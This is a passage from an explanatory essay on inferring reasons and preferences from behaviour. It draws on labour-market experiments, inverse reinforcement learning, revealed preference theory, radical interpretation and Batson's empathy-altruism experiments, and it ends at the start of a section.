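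These leftover amounts may not reflect tastes at all. The subtraction assumes that an employer who expects one more correct answer will offer one more cent. Bohren and colleagues think risk aversion may have lowered both the employers' estimates and their offers. Individual employers' estimates for each group also correlated only weakly with their offers (between 0.10 and 0.15).

Finally, Bohren and colleagues told the employers each group's true average and let them make offers to ten more workers. The premium for Indians fell by half, to 1.07 cents, as expected if it came from a mistake. The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 to 1.69 cents, since employers had underestimated men's lead. The direction of both changes is hard to explain by dislike alone. However, the researchers did not ask for new estimates afterwards, and some employers may have adjusted their offers because they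 thought the researchers wanted them to.

Even these further tests do not always separate beliefs from desires. *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022) describes an experiment in which employers received accurate information about the productivity of Black and White workers, and their responses depended on their implicit biases. A false belief may therefore survive correction because of what someone feels about a group. Asking people for their beliefs can also mislead, since Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found that the design of a question can pull answers towards an uninformative default, even when people have a financial incentive to report accurately.

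### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they try to infer what someone wants from a series of actions. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, a numerical measure of what is valuable in each situation, and learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Economists have done much the same since the 1980s under the name "dynamic discrete choice" (Rawat and Rust, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

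The behaviour is a policy, which specifies what the agent does in each state. The observer usually fixes the agent's beliefs in advance by assuming that it knows how actions lead from one state to another. Rawat and Rust note that without such assumptions, nobody can recover an agent's rewards, beliefs and patience all at once from its behaviour.

Even with these assumptions, many reward functions fit any given policy, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell observed in 2000. The simplest is zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good, so whatever the agent does is optimal. Ng and Russell's method therefore looks for a reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule for choosing among explanations excludes the zero reward, but it is not evidence that the chosen explanation is true.

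Other misfits are harder to spot. Suppose a woman can walk home through the park or along the street. Entering the park is worth 1 to her, entering the street is worth 0, and reaching home afterwards is worth 10 by either route. She discounts the future by a factor γ of 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 90% of its value. The park route is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the street route 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she takes the park.

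Suppose instead that entering the street is worth 9 to her and going home from there is worth nothing, while the rewards on the park route are unchanged. The street is still worth 9 in total, and she still takes the park. She wants to get home in the first description, but in the second she enjoys being in the street and gains nothing more by going home from it.

The second description comes from the first by potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

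R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, Φ is 10 for the street and 0 everywhere else. Entering a state adds its Φ to the reward, and leaving it subtracts the same amount. Over a whole journey these changes cancel out, except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every route, so shaping never changes which route is best.

A perfectly optimal agent shows an observer only which action it likes best in each state. Many researchers assume instead that the agent is noisily rational: it chooses better actions more often but sometimes chooses worse ones. How often it makes mistakes then indicates how strong its preferences are. In the standard version, someone who takes tea 73% of the time and coffee 27% of the time values tea by about one unit more, where the unit depends on how noisy the person is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if an observer assumes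 only that an agent learns to do nearly as well as it could have done, the agent's behaviour reveals its preferred action in each state and nothing more. If the observer assumes noisy rationality, it can put limits on the error in the inferred rewards.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer who knows a noisily rational agent's policy perfectly can still assign any value to being in each state, and that exactly one reward function fits each such assignment. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves ten numbers free, one for each state.

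Cao and colleagues also show that an observer who sees the agent act on the same rewards with two different discount factors can work out those rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them. Suppose the woman becomes less patient, so that γ falls to 0.5. If she wants to get home, the park is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and the street 5, so she still takes the park. If she loves the street, it is worth 9, and she switches to it. It is hard to find someone whose patience has changed but who still has the same tastes.

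Watching the agent in sufficiently different environments also works, provided that the reward for an action in a given state does not depend on where the action leads. If it may, the method can fail because, as Ng and colleagues proved, an optimal agent with shaped rewards then behaves like one with the original rewards in every environment. The observer therefore has to decide in advance what rewards can depend on, much as Dietrich and List's modeller has to decide which properties could matter to an agent.

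Recent work extends these results. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers continuous states and actions, where the same choices still fit rewards that differ by shaping or by arbitrary changes in situations the agent never reaches. Other papers add assumptions to single out one reward function. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalization, which is a condition that only one of the fitting reward functions meets, such as a reward of zero for doing nothing in every state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the options by assuming that the true rewards have a simple mathematical structure. The reward function that either method selects may be wrong if its assumption is false.

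The ambiguity does no harm for some purposes. Google researchers used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A shaped reward function would lead to the same recommendations. The ambiguity matters more to an economist who wants to know how drivers would respond to a new toll, or how much better off they would be without one.

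### Tea, coffee and the perverse agent

So far, we have assumed that the agent pursues its goals well, apart from random slips. Real people also make systematic mistakes, and an observer who allows for these must infer them too. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone then reveals nothing about what a person wants. Their concern was practical, because a machine built to learn people's goals by watching them has to distinguish what people want from what they do by mistake.

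They call whatever turns a person's wants into behaviour a planner. It covers all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A planner takes in a reward function and puts out a policy. Suppose someone always picks tea over coffee. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit:

- She likes tea better, and she is rational.
- She likes coffee better, and she is perfectly perverse, so she always does what is worst by her own lights.
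- She has no preference at all, and she follows a rule to take tea.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Behaviour shows only that the person's planner, applied to her reward function, yields her policy.
2. For any reward function whatever, some planner turns it into that policy. The planner could simply ignore the reward, as the rule-follower's does.
3. Without assumptions about the planner, then, a complete record of her behaviour excludes no reward function.
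4. The natural remedy is Occam's razor, which tells the observer to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.
5. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Any pair that fits yields the policy once a computer runs the planner on the reward, so the policy takes hardly more code than the simplest pair. Turning the policy into a rule-follower with no preferences takes only a few further instructions.
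6. Every sensible pair has a perverse twin that is almost as simple. To construct it, one reverses the reward function and has the planner aim for the worst instead of the best.
7. A sensible pair probably takes more code than the absurd ones, because it must specify exactly how the person's behaviour departs from what she wants.

If all the steps hold, simplicity favours the absurd pairs over the sensible one. The absurd pairs include a third kind, in which the agent is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does at each moment. On that account, someone who runs for a train and misses it wanted to run and then to miss it.

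Armstrong and Mindermann prove the second step in one line, and the fifth and sixth follow from a modest assumption about the programming language. They call the seventh a conjecture and support it with the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much they will pay for goods. A sensible account must give the size of this effect for each kind of goods and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree, both between and within cultures, about what is rational. This is good evidence that verdicts about rationality contain information that is not in the behaviour, but weaker evidence about the complexity of whatever process produces a person's choices.

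### Ruling out the coffee-lover

Observers could put the tea drinker in new situations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) does this with agents who act optimally, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that it resolves the earlier kind of ambiguity. New situations can also count against the explanation that she is following a rule, if the rule covers only the situations on record. But they can't show whether she is rational or perverse, because the two explanations predict the same choice in every situation. If tea goes up to £50 a cup, a rational tea-lover who also cares about money takes the coffee. So does her perverse twin, who likes coffee but likes wasting money even more, and always picks the option she likes least.

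A critic could also reject the measure of simplicity. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some contrived language the sensible pair would be the shortest. They reply that the few operations that turn a sensible pair into an absurd one are short in any reasonable language. However, even a small difference in length may matter a great deal, because in the usual version of the razor each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. An explanation that needs 20 extra bits is therefore about a million times less likely.

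The argument has a gap, because the shortest program for someone's behaviour might itself store what she wants and how she plans. The program for the rule-follower would then contain all of that, plus the instructions for disguising it, and the razor would favour the sensible pair after all. The perverse twin would also need extra code for its two reversals. But in a language where "find the worst" takes less code than "find the best", the twin could have the shorter program, and the choice of language is a poor basis for deciding whether someone likes tea.

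Knowing how people tend to go wrong is a more promising guide. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, including a tendency to overvalue things that are near. Suppose a man takes a detour to avoid a cake shop, but buys a cake whenever his route leads past the door. An observer who knows about this tendency can infer that he would rather not eat cake but gives in when it is near. Random mistakes would not easily explain why he always gives in at the same place.

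Such knowledge can narrow down the explanations without leaving just one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers agents who overlook things because attention is costly. It gives conditions that their behaviour must meet, so an observer can refute this account of an agent whose behaviour violates them. If the behaviour meets them, the observer can infer a set of possible goals and attention costs. A wrong theory of how an agent errs may also mislead the observer. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse how robust inferred rewards are to such mistakes, and they consider it practically impossible for a simple model to capture the true relation between people's preferences and behaviour.

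Psychologists identified many biases by giving people tasks in which the goal seemed obvious, such as earning more money or answering correctly, and assuming that the participants wanted to succeed. Someone who doubted this assumption could redescribe every such bias as an unusual preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann think that observers cannot avoid such assumptions, and call them normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. One might be that people usually get what they want in easy, familiar choices. That assumption is enough to rule out the perverse coffee-lover, who fails at an easy choice every time.

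Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what a person wants is arguably a fact about that person, and evidence other than behaviour may support assumptions about it. The theorem applies to an observer who knows only the policy and the environment. A policy can include speech, so asking the tea drinker what she likes does not by itself settle what she wants, because her perverse twin would also say "tea". What happens in her brain while she decides is not part of the policy.

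## Whether there is a fact about which reasons are the right ones

Some economists would say that if two accounts of a person predict the same choice in every situation, as they do for the tea drinker and her perverse twin, the accounts are equivalent and there is no point in asking which is true. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) is the best-known defence of this position, and philosophers have been responding to it ever since.

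### The case for mindless economics

An economist who wants to predict how a tax on cigarettes will affect sales needs to know how many packs smokers buy at each price. Some of those who cut down will miss smoking badly and others will be glad of the excuse, but a model that predicts sales contains no claim about this, so no discovery about smokers' feelings or brains can contradict it. The economist Bryan Caplan, who criticised Gul and Pesendorfer's essay in a post for Econlib (2006), thought this was the best part of their case. He objected that they come close to defining economics so that psychology can never bear on it, when psychologists do test assumptions that economists make.

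Gul and Pesendorfer accept that economists commonly take ideas for their models from psychology, as the blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) points out. But they object to using psychological data to test the models.

Dietrich and List find three separate claims in the essay:

- **Evidence:** only people's choices may count for or against an economic theory.
- **Content:** an economic theory means no more than what it implies about choices, so two choice-equivalent theories are the same theory.
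- **Method:** an economic theory should represent choices, ideally by treating the agent as maximizing something.

Only the claim about content threatens the idea that there is a fact about the dinner guest's reasons. If it is right, politeness and approval-seeking are the same explanation in different words, as long as they predict the same choices. The claim about evidence would stop an economist from asking the guest, but the guest could still have acted out of politeness rather than a desire for approval. The claim about method concerns only how to write the model down.

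Dietrich and List answer all three by comparing economics with other sciences. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson decades before they had the instruments to detect it, and economists have no more reason than physicists to fix permanently what counts as evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. As for method, whether people maximize anything is an empirical question. Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people often settle for an option that is good enough. Economists who reject his theory doubt that it explains behaviour best, not that it has an acceptable form.

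Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that economists already use evidence other than choices, because their standard theory has content that no general choice procedure can reveal. In an election, for example, a voter has a preference about who wins but chooses only how to mark her own ballot. An economist could ask what she would do if the result were up to her, but her answer would be a verbal report, not a choice.

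### What choices reveal, and what else one has to know

The phrase "revealed preference" covers two theses. The modest, epistemological thesis is that agents' choices are the only evidence for any economic theory. The radical, ontological thesis is that an economic theory entitles us to believe only in choices and patterns of choice, not in mental states. Dietrich and List think that much of the radical thesis's appeal comes from confusing it with the modest one.

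An economist can accept the epistemological thesis and reject the ontological one. The second follows from the first only with the further principle that whatever nobody can observe does not exist, which few people accept elsewhere. Nobody sees an electron, but physicists infer its existence from the trail of droplets it leaves in a cloud chamber. The word "revealed" also suggests that choices are evidence of something other than choices. Dietrich and List regard the epistemological thesis as a coherent but somewhat arbitrary way of separating economics from psychology.

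Paul Samuelson's original project, in 1938, was to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and derive the theory of consumer demand from a restriction on choices alone. He could leave out beliefs because he assumed that consumers knew everything relevant about the goods on offer. Daniel Hausman and other philosophers have argued that without this assumption, choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the agent believes.

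Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, illustrates the argument with two diners. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he goes to Bella Napoli because he believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent, who believes that both are open, makes the same choice because he has the opposite preference.

A revealed preference theorist could count the diners' beliefs among the circumstances of the choice. Guala thinks this is good science but defeats the theorist's purpose of doing without psychological notions. Defining beliefs by behaviour as well does not help, because an observer would have to know the diners' preferences before inferring their beliefs, as with Ann's and Ben's bets on the rain.

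Hausman's argument is very damaging to the view that a preference simply is a choice. It does less harm to the epistemological thesis, because an economist can still use assumptions such as Savage's to fit preferences and beliefs jointly to a large body of choices, and treat the choices as evidence for both.

### The argument for mentalism

Mentalists hold that preferences and beliefs are real states of the agent. Dietrich and List argue for this from three premises:

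1. The best theories of economic decision-making posit things that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In any normal science, researchers provisionally take what their best theories posit to be real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

It follows that economists should provisionally take preferences and beliefs to be real.

Here, a theory posits something if the theory could not be true without it. More exactly, the thing must be present in every admissible model of the theory. A model is a way the world could be that makes the theory true, and it is admissible if it also fits what the theory's users mean by the theory. For example, the standard theory of particle physics posited the Higgs boson before anyone had found it. The approach goes back to Quine, who thought we should learn what exists by looking at what our best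 theories need. Dietrich and List acknowledge that Quine himself distrusted mental states in science.

A sceptic might grant that something real corresponds to the preference ranking in an economist's model, but deny that it is mental. Dietrich and List reply with a mild form of functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays. A state that motivates an agent's actions is at least a good candidate for a preference, and a state that represents the world to the agent is a good candidate for a belief. The model may simplify these states a great deal, as a geologist's model simplifies a volcano.

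The conclusion that preferences and beliefs are real does not establish whether the guest is polite or seeking approval, because both kinds of guest have them. By Dietrich and List's own test, the bare theory that the guest acts on some reasons structure does not posit politeness, because some structures that fit the guest's choices leave it out. The ratio between two utilities likewise fails the test, because it depends on the scale.

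Dietrich and List therefore argue separately that there is a fact about which reasons are the guest's. The rival explanations attribute different thought processes and experiences to the guest, so an honest guest's answer to a question about them should depend on which explanation is right. The explanations also differ in how well they fit with what explains the guest's other conduct, and they may predict different choices in situations nobody has yet observed. Dietrich and List borrow two terms from the economist Peter Wakker. A paramorphic model gets the choices right by whatever means, while a homeomorphic model also matches the agent's inner workings. Dietrich and List think economists should aim for homeomorphic models, which makes sense only if agents have inner workings to match.

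### Challenges to the premises

Defenders of revealed preference can contest the first premise by arguing that economic theories need beliefs but not mental preferences. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts mentalism only about how the options are described. On this approach, Tony chose Bella Napoli from a set of options that, as he saw it, did not include Vesuvio, so he did not choose it over Vesuvio. Once an economist has described the options as the agent sees them, the economist can again treat a preference as a pattern of choice.

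The economist still has to decide which features of an option to include in its description. A natural rule is to include any feature whose presence or absence, as the agent sees it, would change the choice. Critics object that these are the features the agent's motives respond to, so the rule still depends on motives. The dinner guest example supports this objection, because an economist applying the rule has to know whether the guest would take the largest apple if the host were sure not to mind. That is very close to asking whether the guest is polite or wants approval. An economist who only needs to predict what happens at this table can skip the question, because both descriptions lead to the same prediction.

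Christopher Clarke defended a related view in 2016. He held that "preference" is a technical term in economics, and that an economist who says someone prefers tea means that she would choose it in certain circumstances. An economist who holds this view can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind. On this view, there can still be facts about people's reasons, but studying them is a job for psychologists.

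A dispute about explanation challenges the second premise. If a preference is only a pattern of choice, then "she chose tea because she preferred it" seems to explain the choice by citing the choice itself, like Molière's doctor who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection presupposes a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. She argues that they should instead be unificationists, who hold that we explain something by showing that it belongs to a pattern that covers many other things. On this view, a single ranking can explain hundreds of a shopper's purchases, whether or not it is a state inside the shopper that causes them.

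If Vredenburgh is right, a posit can be part of a good explanation without being a hidden cause, and economists would need some further reason to treat preferences as inner states. But unification does little to help us choose between rival reasons. Politeness and approval-seeking fit a dinner guest's choices equally well. Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it also seems to concern what produced the act, and the pattern of choices may be the same whichever motive produced it.

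Some philosophers reject the second premise for every science. Bas van Fraassen holds that we can accept a theory because it is right about everything observable and suspend judgement about the rest. Dietrich and List answer that scientists do not normally pick and choose among a theory's posits like this. When scientists do make an exception, they have independent evidence against the posit. For example, they model water as a continuous fluid while knowing that it consists of molecules. Critics of mentalism would have to produce similar evidence against preferences.

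### Real preferences that need not be mental

Guala accepts that preferences are real and help to explain behaviour, but denies that they are always mental. He regards a preference as a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs, much as solubility is a disposition to dissolve in water. Something underlies the disposition, but it need not be the same thing in every case.

Guala gives the example of Tony, who fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has since refused it three times. One time his stomach turned at the thought of it. Another time he remembered the food poisoning and decided against it. By the last time, he refused out of habit, without thinking. Guala says that Tony had the same preference throughout, but Tony clearly acted on a consideration only when he remembered the illness. So there may be a definite fact about what someone prefers even when the reason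 varies from one occasion to the next or is missing altogether.

In the main argument, Guala compares a car buyer with a committee. The buyer looks at three cars, X, Y and Z, two at a time. To save effort, she picks whichever of the two is better in more respects.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

She takes X over Y because it is faster and more comfortable, Y over Z because it is cheaper and more comfortable, and Z over X because it is cheaper and faster. Her choices form a cycle. Suppose instead that X, Y and Z are candidates for a university post, and the rows show how three members of a hiring committee rank them. If the committee decides between each pair by majority vote, its choices form the same cycle.

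The buyer's choices are circular because of a mental shortcut, and the committee's because of a voting rule. Describing the cars differently might help the buyer, but the committee needs new rules. Even a hard-headed economist therefore has a motive to ask which mechanism produced a pattern of choice, since two agents with identical records may respond differently to attempts to change their behaviour.

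A functionalist could reply that committees have minds too, in a broad sense. Guala answers that this would be useful only if a single science of the mind could explain the preferences of people, committees, robots and hermit crabs (which put up with more electric shocks before leaving a good shell than a poor one). He doubts that there will be such a science, and his own position is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". His disagreement with Dietrich and List has little practical effect for a human dinner guest, because both sides expect psychologists to find something behind the guest's choices.

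### Reasons as the best interpretation

Several philosophers have approached this question by considering an interpreter who tries to make sense of a person's speech and behaviour as a whole. They disagree about how much the best interpretation leaves open.

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist can translate this as "rabbit", but also as "undetached rabbit part". Pointing doesn't help, because whoever points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after deciding which native word means "same", and a linguist who translates "gavagai" differently can also translate that word differently, so that the answers still fit. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything that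 speakers are disposed to say and still conflict. He thought this was worse than ordinary underdetermination, because even the complete physical truth about the speakers would not make one manual right.

We describe people's beliefs and wants in sentences, so Quine's indeterminacy applies to them too. If he was right, richer evidence can narrow a dispute about reasons, but some disagreement will always remain, with no fact to settle it. It is less clear that this includes any dispute people care about. Politeness and approval-seeking are unlike rabbits and rabbit parts, because the polite guest and the approval-seeking guest may well behave differently when the host cannot find out who took which apple. Quine's argument casts more doubt on fine distinctions between ways of wording a reason.

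Davidson took up Quine's problem in his 1973 paper "Radical Interpretation". Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes, so an interpreter who knows neither has to work out both together. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right. He held that if nobody could make sense of a creature's behaviour this way, there would be no reason to credit it with beliefs.

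Davidson's principle of charity rules out the perverse coffee-lover in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. If she always turns down coffee and nothing else in her conduct suggests that she likes it, then on Davidson's view nothing makes it true that she loves coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann said that observers must bring assumptions about rationality from outside the behaviour. Davidson would agree, but add that these assumptions are part of what it means to want something.

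The principle of charity doesn't settle whether a guest is being polite or wants approval, since both are reasonable. To tell which, Davidson's interpreter needs to see and hear more of the guest. Davidson expected some indeterminacy to remain after all the evidence was in, but he thought it as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Richer evidence could therefore settle any dispute about reasons that was more than a difference of notation.

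David Lewis used the same title, "Radical Interpretation", in 1974. He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He answered with a set of constraints. We should attribute to Karl beliefs that are reasonable given his evidence, and desires that make sense given his life history. Together, these beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does and fit the meanings we give to his words. Lewis wrote that if someone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions, differing in more than fine details, this would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints.

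This is more a statement of confidence than an argument, and Quine would not have shared that confidence. But if Lewis was right, richer evidence about the dinner guest could in principle settle everything except, perhaps, the fine details. Lewis started from all the physical facts, so the evidence can include what goes on inside the guest as well as what the guest does.

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) compares beliefs with centres of gravity, which nobody can touch but are very useful for predicting when things will topple over. He contrasts these with the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless. For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than an item-by-item list. He counts beliefs and desires as real because they let us predict people well with very little effort.

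Patterns of this sort can have exceptions, so the same data may fit more than one pattern. Suppose an observer has records of a guest's choices at 100 dinners. One short description is "polite, with 12 lapses". Another is "wants the approval of hosts he admires, with 5 lapses", which has fewer exceptions but requires the observer to list the hosts he admires. Both are much shorter than a list of 100 choices, and they may give different predictions for the 101st dinner. Dennett accepted that in such a case there might be no deeper fact about which description gives the person's real beliefs and desires. Records of more dinners could strongly favour one description, but they might also leave one shorter and the other with fewer exceptions.

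Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs and desires involve something like sentences in the brain, would have expected a definite answer even then. In a doctoral thesis, Owens (2014) defends a position closer to Dennett's, on which describing someone's mental states means describing a whole profile of dispositions to act, feel and think, rather than picking out inner states that each have a particular causal role. Such descriptions can still give causal explanations. On this view, two guests who always take the same apples might differ in their reasons because one feels anxious whenever the host looks over.

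### Preferences made up on the spot

An interpreter could also go wrong by assuming that there is something settled to interpret. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets such as these:

- The safe bet wins $4 with a probability of 35/36 and loses $1 otherwise.
- The long shot wins $16 with a probability of 11/36 and loses $1.50 otherwise.

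On average the safe bet pays about $3.86 and the long shot about $3.85. Many people choose the safe bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the long shot when asked what each is worth. If they looked up how much they liked each bet, the two questions should produce the same ranking. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that how the question is asked affects the result. For instance, someone naming a price may start from the largest prize and adjust downwards too little.

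The psychologist Nick Chater goes much further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs and motives that explains what they do. They improvise their thoughts from moment to moment and mistake them for reports of beliefs and motives they already had. Part of his evidence comes from choice blindness, in which people defend choices they did not make. If Chater is right, the dinner guest may have had no settled motive, and may have made up "I was being polite" and mistaken it for a memory.

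Some of the evidence for constructed preferences has other explanations. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a new option makes it the middle one. For example, a shop adds a very expensive camera and sells more of the one that used to be the most expensive. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) shows that some of marketing researchers' models of this effect follow from rational choice under risk, if buyers are uncertain about their own preferences. A buyer who doesn't know how much picture quality will matter to her can reasonably see the middle camera as the safest choice. But uncertainty alone is not enough, because a buyer with fixed expectations would rank any two cameras the same way whatever else was in the shop. The range on offer must also change her expectations, perhaps about what a good camera costs.

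Guala's account suggests another reply. He discusses prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's proposal that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight than gains. Someone might work out each judgement afresh but always in this way. She would then have a stable disposition without having a stored list of what everything is worth to her.

A preference that someone constructs on the spot may also have a definite cause. If the size of the prize led a person to put a high price on the long shot, that is a fact about what influenced her, even if she had never thought about the bet before. The evidence on constructed preferences therefore counts more strongly against lasting motives than against the idea that something in particular moved the agent on a given occasion. It is also strongest for unfamiliar choices, since few people have a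 settled view about odds of 11 in 36, while most know whether they like tea. Chater himself allows that people improvise by following precedents from their own past, which would make familiar choices fairly stable.

### What to expect as evidence grows

Suppose observers keep learning about the dinner guest from other dinners, from conversation and from measurements they take while the guest is choosing. If mentalists are right, these different kinds of evidence should mostly favour the same reasons, because they are all effects of the same mental states. Three independent pieces of evidence that each favour politeness by 3 to 1 would together favour it by 27 to 1. Guala would expect such agreement about particular choices, but he would also expect study to show that some preferences involve several mechanisms, as it did with Tony's dislike of pepperoni.

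Gul and Pesendorfer's view of what theories mean implies that the new information matters only if it improves predictions of choices. On their view, evidence cannot favor one of two explanations that predict all the same choices. Thoma and Clarke need not predict what psychologists will find, because their views concern what economists mean by "preference".

Davidson and Lewis would expect the dispute to shrink until only notation or fine detail was left. Quine would also expect it to shrink, but never to disappear. Observers may be unable to tell these outcomes apart in practice, because nobody will ever have all the evidence. Dennett's view allows for a more visible failure, in which two incompatible descriptions of the guest both remain useful for prediction for years.

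If Chater is right, the guest's apparent motive should change with the method used to look for it, except where habit has made the guest predictable. Chater would find it hard to explain stable agreement between very different methods in a situation new to the guest. Persistent disagreement would be less decisive, because a mentalist could blame the methods. If the guest cites politeness in one interview and a desire for approval in another, the guest may have no settled motive, or may have one and be bad at reporting it.

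## New choices and evidence from the social setting

To find out the dinner guest's motive, an observer can change the situation so that the three explanations predict different choices. Two changes are enough. In one, the guest is alone and finds the bowl before anyone else has seen it, so nobody will know what the guest took, but the other guests will still eat what is left. In the other, the host passes the bowl round as usual but first tells everyone that all the apples are equally ripe.

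| Explanation | Usual dinner | Nobody will know who took what | Host says all the apples are equally ripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Approval-seeking | Medium | Large | Medium |
| Belief that the largest apple is overripe | Medium | Medium | Large |

When nobody is looking, a polite guest still leaves the largest apple for someone else, while a guest who seeks approval takes it because there is nobody to impress. A guest who distrusts large apples also leaves it when unobserved, but takes it once the host has vouched for it.

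These predictions hold only if the guest believes that the choice is secret and trusts what the host says about the apples. An approval-seeker who suspects that the host is watching will still take the medium apple. The predictions also require the guest to have only one of the three motives. A guest who wants approval and also distrusts large apples takes the medium one in every column of the table, just as a polite guest does, because secrecy removes only the first motive and the host's assurance removes only the second. If a guest still takes the medium apple in secret, the wish for approval was not needed to produce that choice, but the guest may still have wanted approval at the dinner table.

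Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, illustrate the method with two colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to Frank, who has money. She may like him, or she may want him to take her to a concert that weekend. After lunch she finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Batson and Shaw compare her earlier attentiveness to one equation with two unknowns, because either goal would have led her to Frank while he was her only way to the concert. Once she can reach one goal without the other, her behaviour should follow her ultimate goal, the one she pursues for its own sake.

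### Helping Elaine, or leaving

Daniel Batson and other psychologists had by then used this method in more than 20 experiments on whether people ever help someone for that person's sake. Batson and Shaw call a motive altruistic if its ultimate goal is to increase another person's welfare, and egoistic if its ultimate goal is to increase one's own. A helper who feels good afterwards can still have acted altruistically if the good feeling was only a side effect.

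Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy produces an altruistic motive. By empathy he means feelings such as sympathy and tenderness towards someone in need. The most popular rival hypothesis was that people who feel empathy help in order to end their own discomfort at watching someone suffer. Either motive can lead someone to help, but walking away ends their own discomfort without helping the person in need.

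In a 1981 experiment, 44 women studying psychology watched what they took to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, who was receiving electric shocks while she worked on a task. Elaine was in fact an accomplice of the researchers, and the broadcast was a recording. She explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to mild shocks, and the experimenter then asked the observer whether she would take Elaine's place. The researchers varied two things:

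- **Escape.** They told some observers that they could go if they declined, and others that they would have to watch eight more rounds of shocks.
- **Empathy.** They gave each observer a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. To raise empathy, they made the answers very similar to the observer's own. To lower it, they made them very different.

The table gives the share of women who offered to take the shocks. Each group had 11 members.

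| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Both hypotheses predict that women who feel little empathy will leave if they can, and most of them did. Their predictions differ for women who feel a lot of empathy. If those women mainly wanted to end their own discomfort, far fewer should have helped when leaving was easy than when it was difficult. But ten of eleven helped when leaving was easy, and nine of eleven helped when it was difficult.

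These groups are small, but Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments that varied escape in a different way and used another kind of need. The pattern broke when they told participants that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even those who felt empathy then tended to leave if they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* treats this as compatible with Batson's hypothesis, because a strong wish to avoid pain can outweigh a real concern for someone else. Batson's team had expected the result for that reason, but they could have used the same reasoning to explain away a failure in the original experiment. The hypothesis therefore makes a firm prediction only when combined with an assumption about how much the participants minded the shocks.

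### Selfish motives that leaving would not satisfy

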